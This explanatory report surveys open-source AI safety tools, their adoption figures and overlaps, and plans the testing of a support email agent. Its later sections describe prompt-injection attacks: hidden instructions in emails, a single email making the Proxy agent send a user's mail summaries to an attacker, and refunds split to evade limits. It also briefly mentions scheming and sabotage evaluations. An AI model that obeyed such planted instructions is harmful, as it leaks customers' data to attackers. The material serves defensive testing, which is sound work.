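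In September 2026, the download-counting site Pepy listed 3.69 million downloads of Inspect over 30 days and 115.5 million in total. A team that reinstalls Inspect for each of 200 automated tests a day makes 6,000 downloads a month, so about 600 such teams could account for the monthly figure. The most downloaded version in the previous quarter dated from before late May. New users normally get the latest version, so most of the older version's 1.5 million downloads probably came from automated systems set to install that specific version.

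Sites that track downloads can report different figures for the same package. Most users install Promptfoo from npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. In April 2026, Socket's *promptfoo* listed 228,000 weekly npm downloads and DepScope's *promptfoo* listed 184,852. Snyk listed 66,454 in June. Use may have fallen, or Snyk may have been showing an old figure.

The table gives recent counts for some tools of each kind, with weekly figures converted to 30 days. It also draws on DepScope's *pyrit*, DepScope's *transformer_lens* (2026) and PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall*. OpenInference is a set of add-ons from Arize, which makes Phoenix. The add-on in the table records an application's calls to OpenAI's models.

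| Kind | Tool | Downloads a month | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Inspect | 3,690,000 | September 2026 | Pepy |
| Red-teaming | Promptfoo | About 980,000 | April 2026 | Socket |
| Red-teaming | PyRIT | About 68,000 | April 2026 | DepScope |
| Interpretability | TransformerLens | About 85,000 | April 2026 | DepScope |
| Monitoring | OpenInference for OpenAI | 129,000 | April 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |
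| Guardrails | LlamaFirewall | 6,300 | May 2026 | PyPI Stats |
| Governance | Any | No good figure | | |

These numbers are too rough to rank the tools. According to Estève, the site that supplied LlamaFirewall's figure counts only downloads by pip, while Pepy's totals are higher. Even so, Inspect's count is nearly 600 times LlamaFirewall's, and a gap that big is probably not just due to different counting rules. Guardrail models such as Llama Guard are missing because people usually download them from Hugging Face.

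The use of governance tools is the hardest to measure. Install counts are a poor measure of how much Deon is used, because an employee can install it once and use its checklist for years, or paste the questions into a document without installing anything. Risk registers and completed questionnaires usually stay inside the organisation. People do publish model cards, but many are incomplete, so counting them would overstate how many people use the form properly.

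### Dependent packages and citations

A dependent package is a published package that can't work without the tool. Its developer had to write code around the tool, which takes far more commitment than giving it a star. Hao He and colleagues found 738 packages linked to repositories with star campaigns. Half of these packages had at least 380 stars, but 70% had no dependent packages.

Counting the packages and repositories that depend on a tool works for libraries, but not for programs people run directly. Ecosyste.ms lists no dependent packages and one dependent repository for Promptfoo, because people run it from the command line instead of building on it. A better method is to search public repositories for its settings file, usually called promptfooconfig.yaml. This finds projects that have at least set the tool up, though not those in private repositories.

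Fake packages can also inflate a tool's count of dependents. Swierzy and colleagues studied tea, a scheme designed to reward open-source projects partly according to how many other packages depend on them. It gave people a reason to publish thousands of worthless packages that listed their own projects as dependencies. The researchers flagged 71,710 packages on npm, about 2% of the total, using signs such as dependencies that had nearly all appeared within four weeks of the package itself. They checked 100 of these by hand and confirmed that all were fake. Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were fakes.

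One sign of manipulation was that many of the projects at the top of tea's ranking had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week. Swierzy and colleagues recommend looking for such mismatches, and for a long history, which is harder to fake than a current total.

Citations are limited evidence of how much a tool is used. For example, the comparison of garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval by Brokman and colleagues cited each tool while showing how often its scorer was wrong. Companies that use a tool privately seldom write papers about it, and a new tool's first citations take months to appear. Readers can check a few of the citing papers to see whether the researchers ran the tool.

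### Promptfoo's 350,000 developers

When Webster and D'Angelo announced the sale of Promptfoo to OpenAI in March 2026, they wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used it and 130,000 were active each month. They also said that teams at more than 25% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, relied on it. The Next Web's article on the sale, *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, reported different figures of more than 125,000 developers and over 30 Fortune 500 companies.

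Both sets of figures may be right. The Next Web's figures date from July 2025, when Promptfoo raised money from investors, and the 30 companies it counted were running the firm's enterprise platform in production. The founders' 25% means at least 125 companies and presumably includes teams that use only the free program. Outsiders can't tell how much use is needed for a company to be counted, and one engineer at a company of 100,000 people might be enough.

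The growth in the number of developers is less clear. If 125,000 people had ever used Promptfoo by July 2025, the total nearly tripled in eight months. If 125,000 was the number of active users, the comparable figure for March 2026 was 130,000, an increase of only about 4%.

Webster and D'Angelo don't explain how they counted. A firm can count accounts, email addresses or computers that report back to it. If it counts computers, a developer with a laptop and a desktop may be counted twice, and an automated test that starts a new cloud computer for each run may look like hundreds of developers.

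The download figures can't show how many people use Promptfoo. Socket's 228,000 downloads a week would be about 7.5 a month for each of the 130,000 active developers, which is plausible. But about 1,600 automated systems that each installed Promptfoo 20 times a day would produce the same total. The monthly user count and the 25% figure therefore remain the founders' claims, made while they were selling the firm. The Next Web also lists teams at Anthropic and Google as users, but it takes this from Promptfoo's website.

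The broadband company can make its choice without resolving any of this. If 30 very large companies were paying to run Promptfoo's platform in 2025, the tool had serious users. That figure also came from Promptfoo, but investors put in $18.4 million that month, and they would normally check a customer list first.

### Who uses Inspect and Petri

Inspect has about an eighth of Promptfoo's stars, but some of the most experienced testers of advanced models depend on it. Mischa Spiegelmock of METR calls it "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations in a statement that UK AISI published with its Engineering Playbook. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, retired its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. Apollo said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". UK AISI says other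 government institutions have also adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them.

Apollo's decision is better evidence than thousands of stars, because replacing a working system takes a lot of work and Apollo's staff know what such a system needs. The two tools also have different audiences. A great many programmers build applications on language models, while probably only a few dozen organisations test the most advanced models in depth. If 30 out of 40 such organisations used Inspect, it would be the main tool for that work and still have few stars.

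UK AISI makes Inspect and chose these examples, and a maker's list leaves out organisations that tried a tool and gave up. METR's statement is fairly easy to check because METR also contributes code to Inspect, and its changes should appear in the project's public history. Other lists are harder to verify. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research bodies that promotes open AI, says dozens of organisations use lm-evaluation-harness internally, including NVIDIA and Cohere. It doesn't say what they use it for or where the list came from.

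A published evaluation is more informative than a list of adopters because it shows what somebody did with the tool. Anthropic says that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is regular use on important products, but Anthropic built Petri, so it doesn't show that anyone else would choose it. UK AISI did choose Petri for its sabotage audits, but it used an extended version, which a list of adopters would not have shown.

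Developers usually describe their tests of a major model in a system card, a report they publish with the release. A system card can be good evidence that a developer used a particular tool, but only if it names the software. For example, Cybench is available in Inspect Evals, but developers can also run it with other software, so a Cybench score in a system card doesn't show that the developer used Inspect. If the card doesn't mention Inspect, the developer may still have used it and reported only the score.

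### What surveys of practitioners can add

The results of a survey about which tools people use depend on who answers. Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance about trust and safety in 2024 and received 110 responses. About half of the respondents came from enterprises, and academics were the next largest group. Most respondents were in the United States.

The Alliance had just over 140 members at the time, and 19%, or about 27, were enterprises. Around 55 respondents said they worked for an enterprise. Either several people from the same company answered, or some classified their employers differently from the Alliance. A tool that one big company uses could therefore be counted several times.

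The survey is more useful on what people felt they lacked. Respondents didn't trust current benchmarks. They wanted better safety evaluations most, followed by automated red-teaming and better guardrails. On average, they rated the importance of safety to their applications at about 8 out of 10. Under "other tools", they named IBM's Granite Guardian, Citadel Lens, LibrAI and software they had written themselves.

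The sample of 110 wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points for a result of 50%. Meta and IBM, which both publish guardrails, led the group that ran the survey. The answers are also old for this field and predate Petri.

Many of the 35 practitioners whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had written their own tools. An open-source tool's main competitor may often be a script that one employee wrote quickly, and counts of stars or downloads don't include such scripts.

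The broadband company should probably spend an hour asking two or three firms with similar chatbots what they run and what went wrong. It could also search each tool's public issue list for reports from people who test refunds or customer databases. Swierzy and colleagues similarly suggest starting from projects one already trusts and seeing which others those projects rely on. If the other firms all use their own scripts, the company should ask why before building its release process around Promptfoo.

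## Where the tools overlap, and how to combine them for one release

A team that installs several safety tools often gets fewer independent checks than it expects. Some of the tools run on top of others, and this shared code is mostly a convenience. Some use the same classifier as the product they are testing, which can make the test worthless.

### Tools built on other tools

0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, has released a scanner that runs on garak. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the scanner adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans, reports and comparisons between models. The open-source version came with 179 community probes and six from 0DIN's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for new attacks. A paid edition includes nearly 500 probes for attacks 0DIN hasn't made public yet.

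In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, which it built on PyRIT. Microsoft says PyRIT mainly helps security researchers attack a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers who are still building one.

| Tool | Runs on | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0DIN scanner | garak | Graphical interface, scheduling, bug bounty probes |
| RAMPART | PyRIT | Tests that programmers run after each code change |
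| Petri | Inspect | An auditor model that improvises conversations |
| Bloom | Petri, and through it Inspect | Measurement of one behaviour across many scenarios |
| COMPL-AI | Inspect | Tests grouped by the principles of the EU's AI Act |

Agreement between two related tools can be weak evidence. If garak and the 0DIN scanner run the same probes and both find nothing, the second scan adds little. The bug bounty probes are more independent, because 0DIN scores them with its own software, JEF. A fault in Inspect could affect Petri, Bloom and COMPL-AI at once, and a fix in garak may not reach users of the 0DIN scanner until Mozilla adopts it. Anyone who relies on a tool built on another should therefore check that both projects are still active.

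### One program for evaluation and red-teaming

Some tools can be used for both benchmarking and red-teaming. In an August 2025 comparison of tools, Yee (2025) lists Promptfoo as useful for both. Project Moonshot also does both but separates them in its interface. Inspect can also send attacks, although Yee finds its support for multi-turn conversations a little clunky for red-teaming.

With a combined program, the broadband company has to connect its chatbot only once, but a fault in that connection affects every test. If the connection drops attachments, the fraudulent invoice never reaches the model, and the company records a pass. The company can easily check for this by sending an attachment that contains a harmless code word and asking the chatbot to repeat it.

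### When the filter also scores the test

Suppose a test draws 1,000 harmful replies from a chatbot, and its guardrail stops 900 of them, so 100 reach the user. If the harness scores those 100 with the guardrail's own classifier, it will report no harmful replies, because the classifier has already passed all of them. An independent scorer that detects 90% of harmful replies would report about 90.

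More generally, the number reported is

N × (1 − s) × c

where N is the number of harmful replies, s is the share that the filter stops, and c is the share of the filter's misses that the scorer catches. With the same classifier in both places, c is 0. With an unrelated scorer it might be 0.9, and with a classifier trained on similar data perhaps 0.5, which would give a report of 50. A published detection rate doesn't reveal c, because developers measure it on harmful replies in general and not on the ones that a particular filter missed.

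The same mistake can exaggerate how much the filter helps. The classifier would flag 900 harmful replies with the filter off and none with it on, so the filter would seem to have removed every harmful reply when it had removed only 90% of them.

Teams can easily make this mistake with ModelBench, the open-source software that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLCommons' *ModelBench*, the documentation for the early version 0.5.1, says that Llama Guard judged the responses and calls the project a proof of concept. By late 2025 there were four versions of the test, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*:

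| Test | Prompts | Scorer | May users publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open source, such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open source, such as Llama Guard | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Private group of models | No |
| Official | 12,000, kept secret | Private group of models | Yes |

A team that filters its chatbot with Llama Guard and runs either offline test with Llama Guard as the scorer will get a result that is far too good. This set-up looks normal, since the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* says that people can run the benchmark on systems with or without guardrails, and the benchmark's technical paper, *AILuminate* (2025), advises users of open-source systems to include the provider's safety filters. MLCommons says that the offline practice test should broadly match the official one in most circumstances, but a system that uses the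 scorer as its filter is presumably an exception.

The official test should reduce the problem because its scorer combines several models. But MLCommons keeps the scorer private, so a team can't measure how much the scorer's errors overlap with those of the team's own filter.

Two classifiers can also share a definition of harm. Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard* explains that the model checks text against 14 hazard categories from MLCommons. A second classifier with the same categories might catch insults that Llama Guard missed, but neither would flag a false promise about a £40 refund.

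François and colleagues make a similar point about searching stored conversations. A classifier that missed something in live use will miss it again in the logs, so they suggest a larger and slower model for the second search. Their example is a small Llama Guard for the live system and the largest ShieldGemma for the logs. The second model also has to be good at the job. In BELLS-O, the smallest ShieldGemma caught only 18% of harmful replies, so a scorer like that would report about 18 of the 100 in the example. (The largest version may do better.)

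### Planning the release of an email agent

Suppose the broadband company now wants its chatbot to read the support mailbox and send replies. The model has open weights, and a team of three has a few weeks to prepare the release.

The team should start with the threat model, because anyone who knows the support address can now attack the model by email, including people who aren't customers. François and colleagues give the example of Proxy, a web agent that the company Convergence released with no defences. In March 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the co-authors, found that a single email could make Proxy summarise all of a user's emails and send the summaries to an attacker.

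The company can prevent much of this before it tests anything. Ordinary code can let the agent open only the account that matches the sender's address, and reply only to the address on that account. If a fraudster forges a customer's address, the reply goes to the real customer.

The code should also cap each customer's total refunds for the month, because a customer could stay under the refund limit by asking for £50 in ten separate emails. François and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a banking agent splits a suspicious $30,000 transfer into three of $9,999 that each look harmless.

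The company could also have a person approve each email before it goes out. François and colleagues place this kind of approval towards the safer end of a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because every interruption makes the agent less useful. Approving 300 emails a day at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes. That is probably worth the time for the first few weeks. After that, staff could approve only the emails that mention money.

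Two evaluations should be enough, and Inspect can run both. The first rewrites the 400 support questions as emails, some in Polish or with an earlier exchange quoted underneath. The team can compare the results with the chat version's answers question by question. The second is the refund task, with a fake mail server added alongside the fake refund service.

The next step is red-teaming. The company can add the mailbox to its existing Promptfoo description of the chatbot and scan again. It also needs about 40 emails with instructions hidden in different places, such as white text, a quoted message, an attached invoice or the sender's name. Fixed emails alone would make the agent look safer than it is. *AILuminate* reports a preliminary study by the firm PRISM Eval in which repeatedly adjusting prompts raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The techniques that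 worked on one system were often less effective on others, so attacks borrowed from another product may fail even if this agent is vulnerable. The team should have PyRIT's attacking model rewrite the emails that fail to manipulate the agent.

### Repeating the attacks after every change

Each successful attack should become a permanent test, and RAMPART is designed for this. Its tests run in pytest, a standard tool for testing Python code, so programmers can add a new ability to the agent and a safety test for it in the same change.

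Microsoft's *Overview* divides the tests into attacks and probes. Probes here are checks for good behaviour, though garak uses the word for its attacks. In an attack, RAMPART plants the poisoned content, then talks to the agent and looks for a sign that the attack worked. For the broadband company, the sign would be an email to an address that isn't on the customer's account. A probe might send an ordinary question about an engineer's visit and check that the agent answers. The company needs both kinds of test, just as AgentDojo checks both the user's task and the attacker's.

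RAMPART can check which tools the agent called and what changed as a result, so these tests don't need a judge model. It also records a separate error status when the surrounding system fails, which helps testers avoid mistaking a mail server failure for safe behavior by the agent.

The company would still have to write an adapter that connects Microsoft's *RAMPART* to the agent, and probably code that puts test emails in the mailbox. Microsoft describes RAMPART as covering a broad range of harms, but the only type of attack listed in its documentation in June 2026 was the one the company most needs to test for, instructions hidden in content that the agent reads.

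Because a model's behaviour varies, RAMPART can run each test several times and require a minimum pass rate. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. That threshold is reasonable for a probe, such as checking whether the agent gives a reference number, but far too low for a data leak. If the agent resists an attack 80% of the time, a fraudster who sends five emails has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

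A low pass mark with few runs is also a poor way to tell good agents from bad ones. The table shows how often an agent would pass under two rules.

| How often the agent is really safe | Passes if 8 of 10 runs are safe | Passes only if all 30 runs are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.99% | 74% |
| 95% | 98.8% | 21% |
| 90% | 93% | 4% |
| 70% | 38% | Under 0.01% |

Under the looser rule, an agent that gives in to 30% of attempts still passes more than a third of the time. The rule can also be annoying. If the company has 20 such tests and the agent is safe 90% of the time on each, all 20 will pass together only 23% of the time. Programmers will soon learn to rerun the tests until everything passes, which defeats the purpose.

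The stricter rule suits anything that leaks data or pays out money. An agent that is safe 99% of the time will fail it in about a quarter of cases, but those failures are worth catching because a fraudster can easily send 100 emails. Running forty attacks 30 times each takes more than three hours at ten seconds per run, so the company could run each attack three times after every change and do the full set overnight.

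After an attack succeeds, the team has to check that its fix works on more than that one email. Microsoft's incident response team used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of a reported vulnerability, then applied its fixes and tested them on the variants. Kumar told Help Net Security that this took hours instead of weeks, though he was promoting the tool at the time. A fix that engineers have adjusted to 100 variants may still fail on the next one. It would be safer to develop the fix on 70 of the variants and keep the other 30 for a final test.

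### Filters, traces and a record of the evidence

For live use, the company could run PIGuard on incoming emails to look for hidden instructions, and Granite Guardian on replies. If it does, it shouldn't also use Granite Guardian to score its red-teaming results. The checks on addresses and refunds stay in ordinary code.

Langfuse can store the traces. The company could first remove personal details from them with Presidio, an open tool that François and colleagues list for finding and anonymising such details in text and images.

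The last step is to write a short record that links every claim about the agent to a log. RAMPART can save its results as JSON, a text format that other programs can read, and Inspect already keeps logs.

| Claim | Evidence | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers email about as accurately as chat | Inspect log for the 400 questions | The model or its instructions change |
| In 1,200 runs, no hidden instruction sent an email to an address not on the account | RAMPART report and the fake mail server's log | Anything changes |
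| No customer can get more than the monthly refund limit | Test of the code and the fake ledger | The refund code changes |
| The reply filter catches most abusive replies | Replies that two employees labelled | The filter or its threshold changes |

Wording the second claim as "The agent resists prompt injection" would go well beyond the evidence. Even 1,200 clean runs cover only 40 attacks, with 30 runs each. By the rule of thumb for clean scans, any one of those attacks could still work up to 10% of the time.

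*AILuminate* requires a developer who advertises a result to keep the system's weights, standing instructions and safety features as they were in the test. If someone adds new instructions, the developer must present the system as untested. The broadband company could apply this rule to its own record and run the tests again even after adding a friendlier greeting to the instructions.

### Which tools to leave out

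The team doesn't need interpretability tools, although open weights would let it use them. It needs to know whether the agent sends data to the wrong person, which it can check in the mail server's log. Even if the team learned why the model obeyed a hidden instruction, the best fix would still be to restrict which addresses the agent can email.

Petri can also wait, because searching the traces for promises made after failed refunds covers the company's main worry about honesty. A Petri audit would make more sense when the company switches to another model. A second scanner, a general safety benchmark and a web application for risk registers would all take time away from the email tests.

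Other organisations should choose different tools. UK AISI, for example, tests models that other people build and has no customers to protect, so it has little use for live traces or refund rules. It needs demanding agent tasks, strong sandboxes and many repeated runs to find out what a model can do at its best. It also needs to test models with their filters off, because anyone who obtains the weights can remove the filters. Interpretability is easier to justify for a government evaluator, which may have to look for behaviour that a model conceals.

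A university group with a new defence against hidden instructions would probably begin with AgentDojo, because readers could compare the group's results with those of other papers. The group would use open-weight models, fix the version of everything and publish the transcripts. It wouldn't need a pass mark, since no release depends on the result.

### Gaps in the Columbia map

The broadband company can find an open tool for each step of its plan, but teams with other problems may not. In proceedings last updated in April 2025, François and colleagues mapped the tools available for five kinds of risk at five stages: data collection, model tuning, filtering, evaluation and monitoring.

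The map has many gaps. For bias, it lists datasets and evaluation tools but nothing for tuning, filtering or monitoring. It identifies no good benchmark or leaderboard for leaks of personal data. Training-time defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection were mostly research projects rather than finished tools, and filters for harmful content mainly covered English text in chatbots.

A full row can also be misleading. For content safety, the map lists Llama Guard for filtering and, for evaluation, ModelBench with Llama Guard as its scorer. A developer who took one tool from each column could end up using the same classifier for both filtering and evaluation.

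Child safety has some of the most serious gaps:

| Stage | What François and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Data | Few dedicated datasets, and those only in English; one requires approval from the child protection organisation Thorn |
| Tuning | Few tools |
| Filtering | Mostly matching against databases of known abuse images, often with restricted access |
| Evaluation | No open benchmark specifically for child safety |
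| Monitoring | Few tools, mainly for tracing where an image came from |

The filtering gap is partly technical. These filters calculate a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint for an image, and compare it with the hashes of images that investigators have already identified. This works well for copies, but the filter will normally miss a newly generated image because it has no entry in the database. The method suits a social network, where people share the same files, much better than a model that makes new ones.

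The lack of data is largely a legal problem. Possessing or sharing child sexual abuse material is a crime in many countries, even for someone building a detector. François and colleagues say that datasets are hard to share because such work has no clear legal protection. An open benchmark faces a similar obstacle, because testing whether an image model produces this material might create some.

### What ROOST has released

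Columbia and Mozilla later helped launch ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that builds free safety software. It started in February 2025 with more than $27 million from an initiative of Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025).

ROOST's two main tools are Osprey and Coop. The Institute of Global Politics' *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey* describes Osprey as a tool for investigating incidents and acting on them at scale. It helps staff notice, for example, that a group of accounts is working together. Coop manages the work of human reviewers, and ROOST built it on technology from the company Cove. Coop's first version came out in February 2026. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* says that this version could match images against known hashes, and that it displayed images in greyscale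 and played videos without sound by default to reduce the strain on reviewers.

Version 1.0 followed in June. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* says that any organisation can now use free software on its own servers to review suspected abuse material and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that collects such reports. One user estimated that its annual spending on safety tools had fallen by about 95%. ROOST doesn't name this user or say whether the estimate includes the cost of the staff who run the software.

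Coop deals with what people do after a filter has flagged something, which the map had no column for. It doesn't fill most of the gaps in the table. Its hash matching still finds only known images, and Coop did not yet work with Osprey when version 1.0 came out, so a reviewer in Coop couldn't see what Osprey had flagged.

ROOST's collection of open models may help more with new material. Alongside *Coop for Kyodo*, ROOST announced several additions to the collection, including Roblox's Sentinel, which looks for serious risks in large volumes of chat, and Shieldstral, a Mistral classifier for images and text. Chatbots add further risks because young people also use them for companionship and emotional support. Mila (2026), an AI institute in Quebec, said in June that developers had few open tools to detect harms specific to such conversations, and announced a partnership with ROOST to build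 some. ROOST has since presented a small guardrail from Mila for suicide prevention.

On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced a study, led by Rebecca Portnoff, of how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. It should produce a practical guide to evaluating detectors. The guide would help a company choose a filter, but developers would still lack an open test of whether their own model produces the material.

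The broadband company has little use for Coop because it doesn't host public content. But its email agent accepts attachments from strangers, so before the release the company should decide who will deal with an illegal image and where the law requires them to report it.
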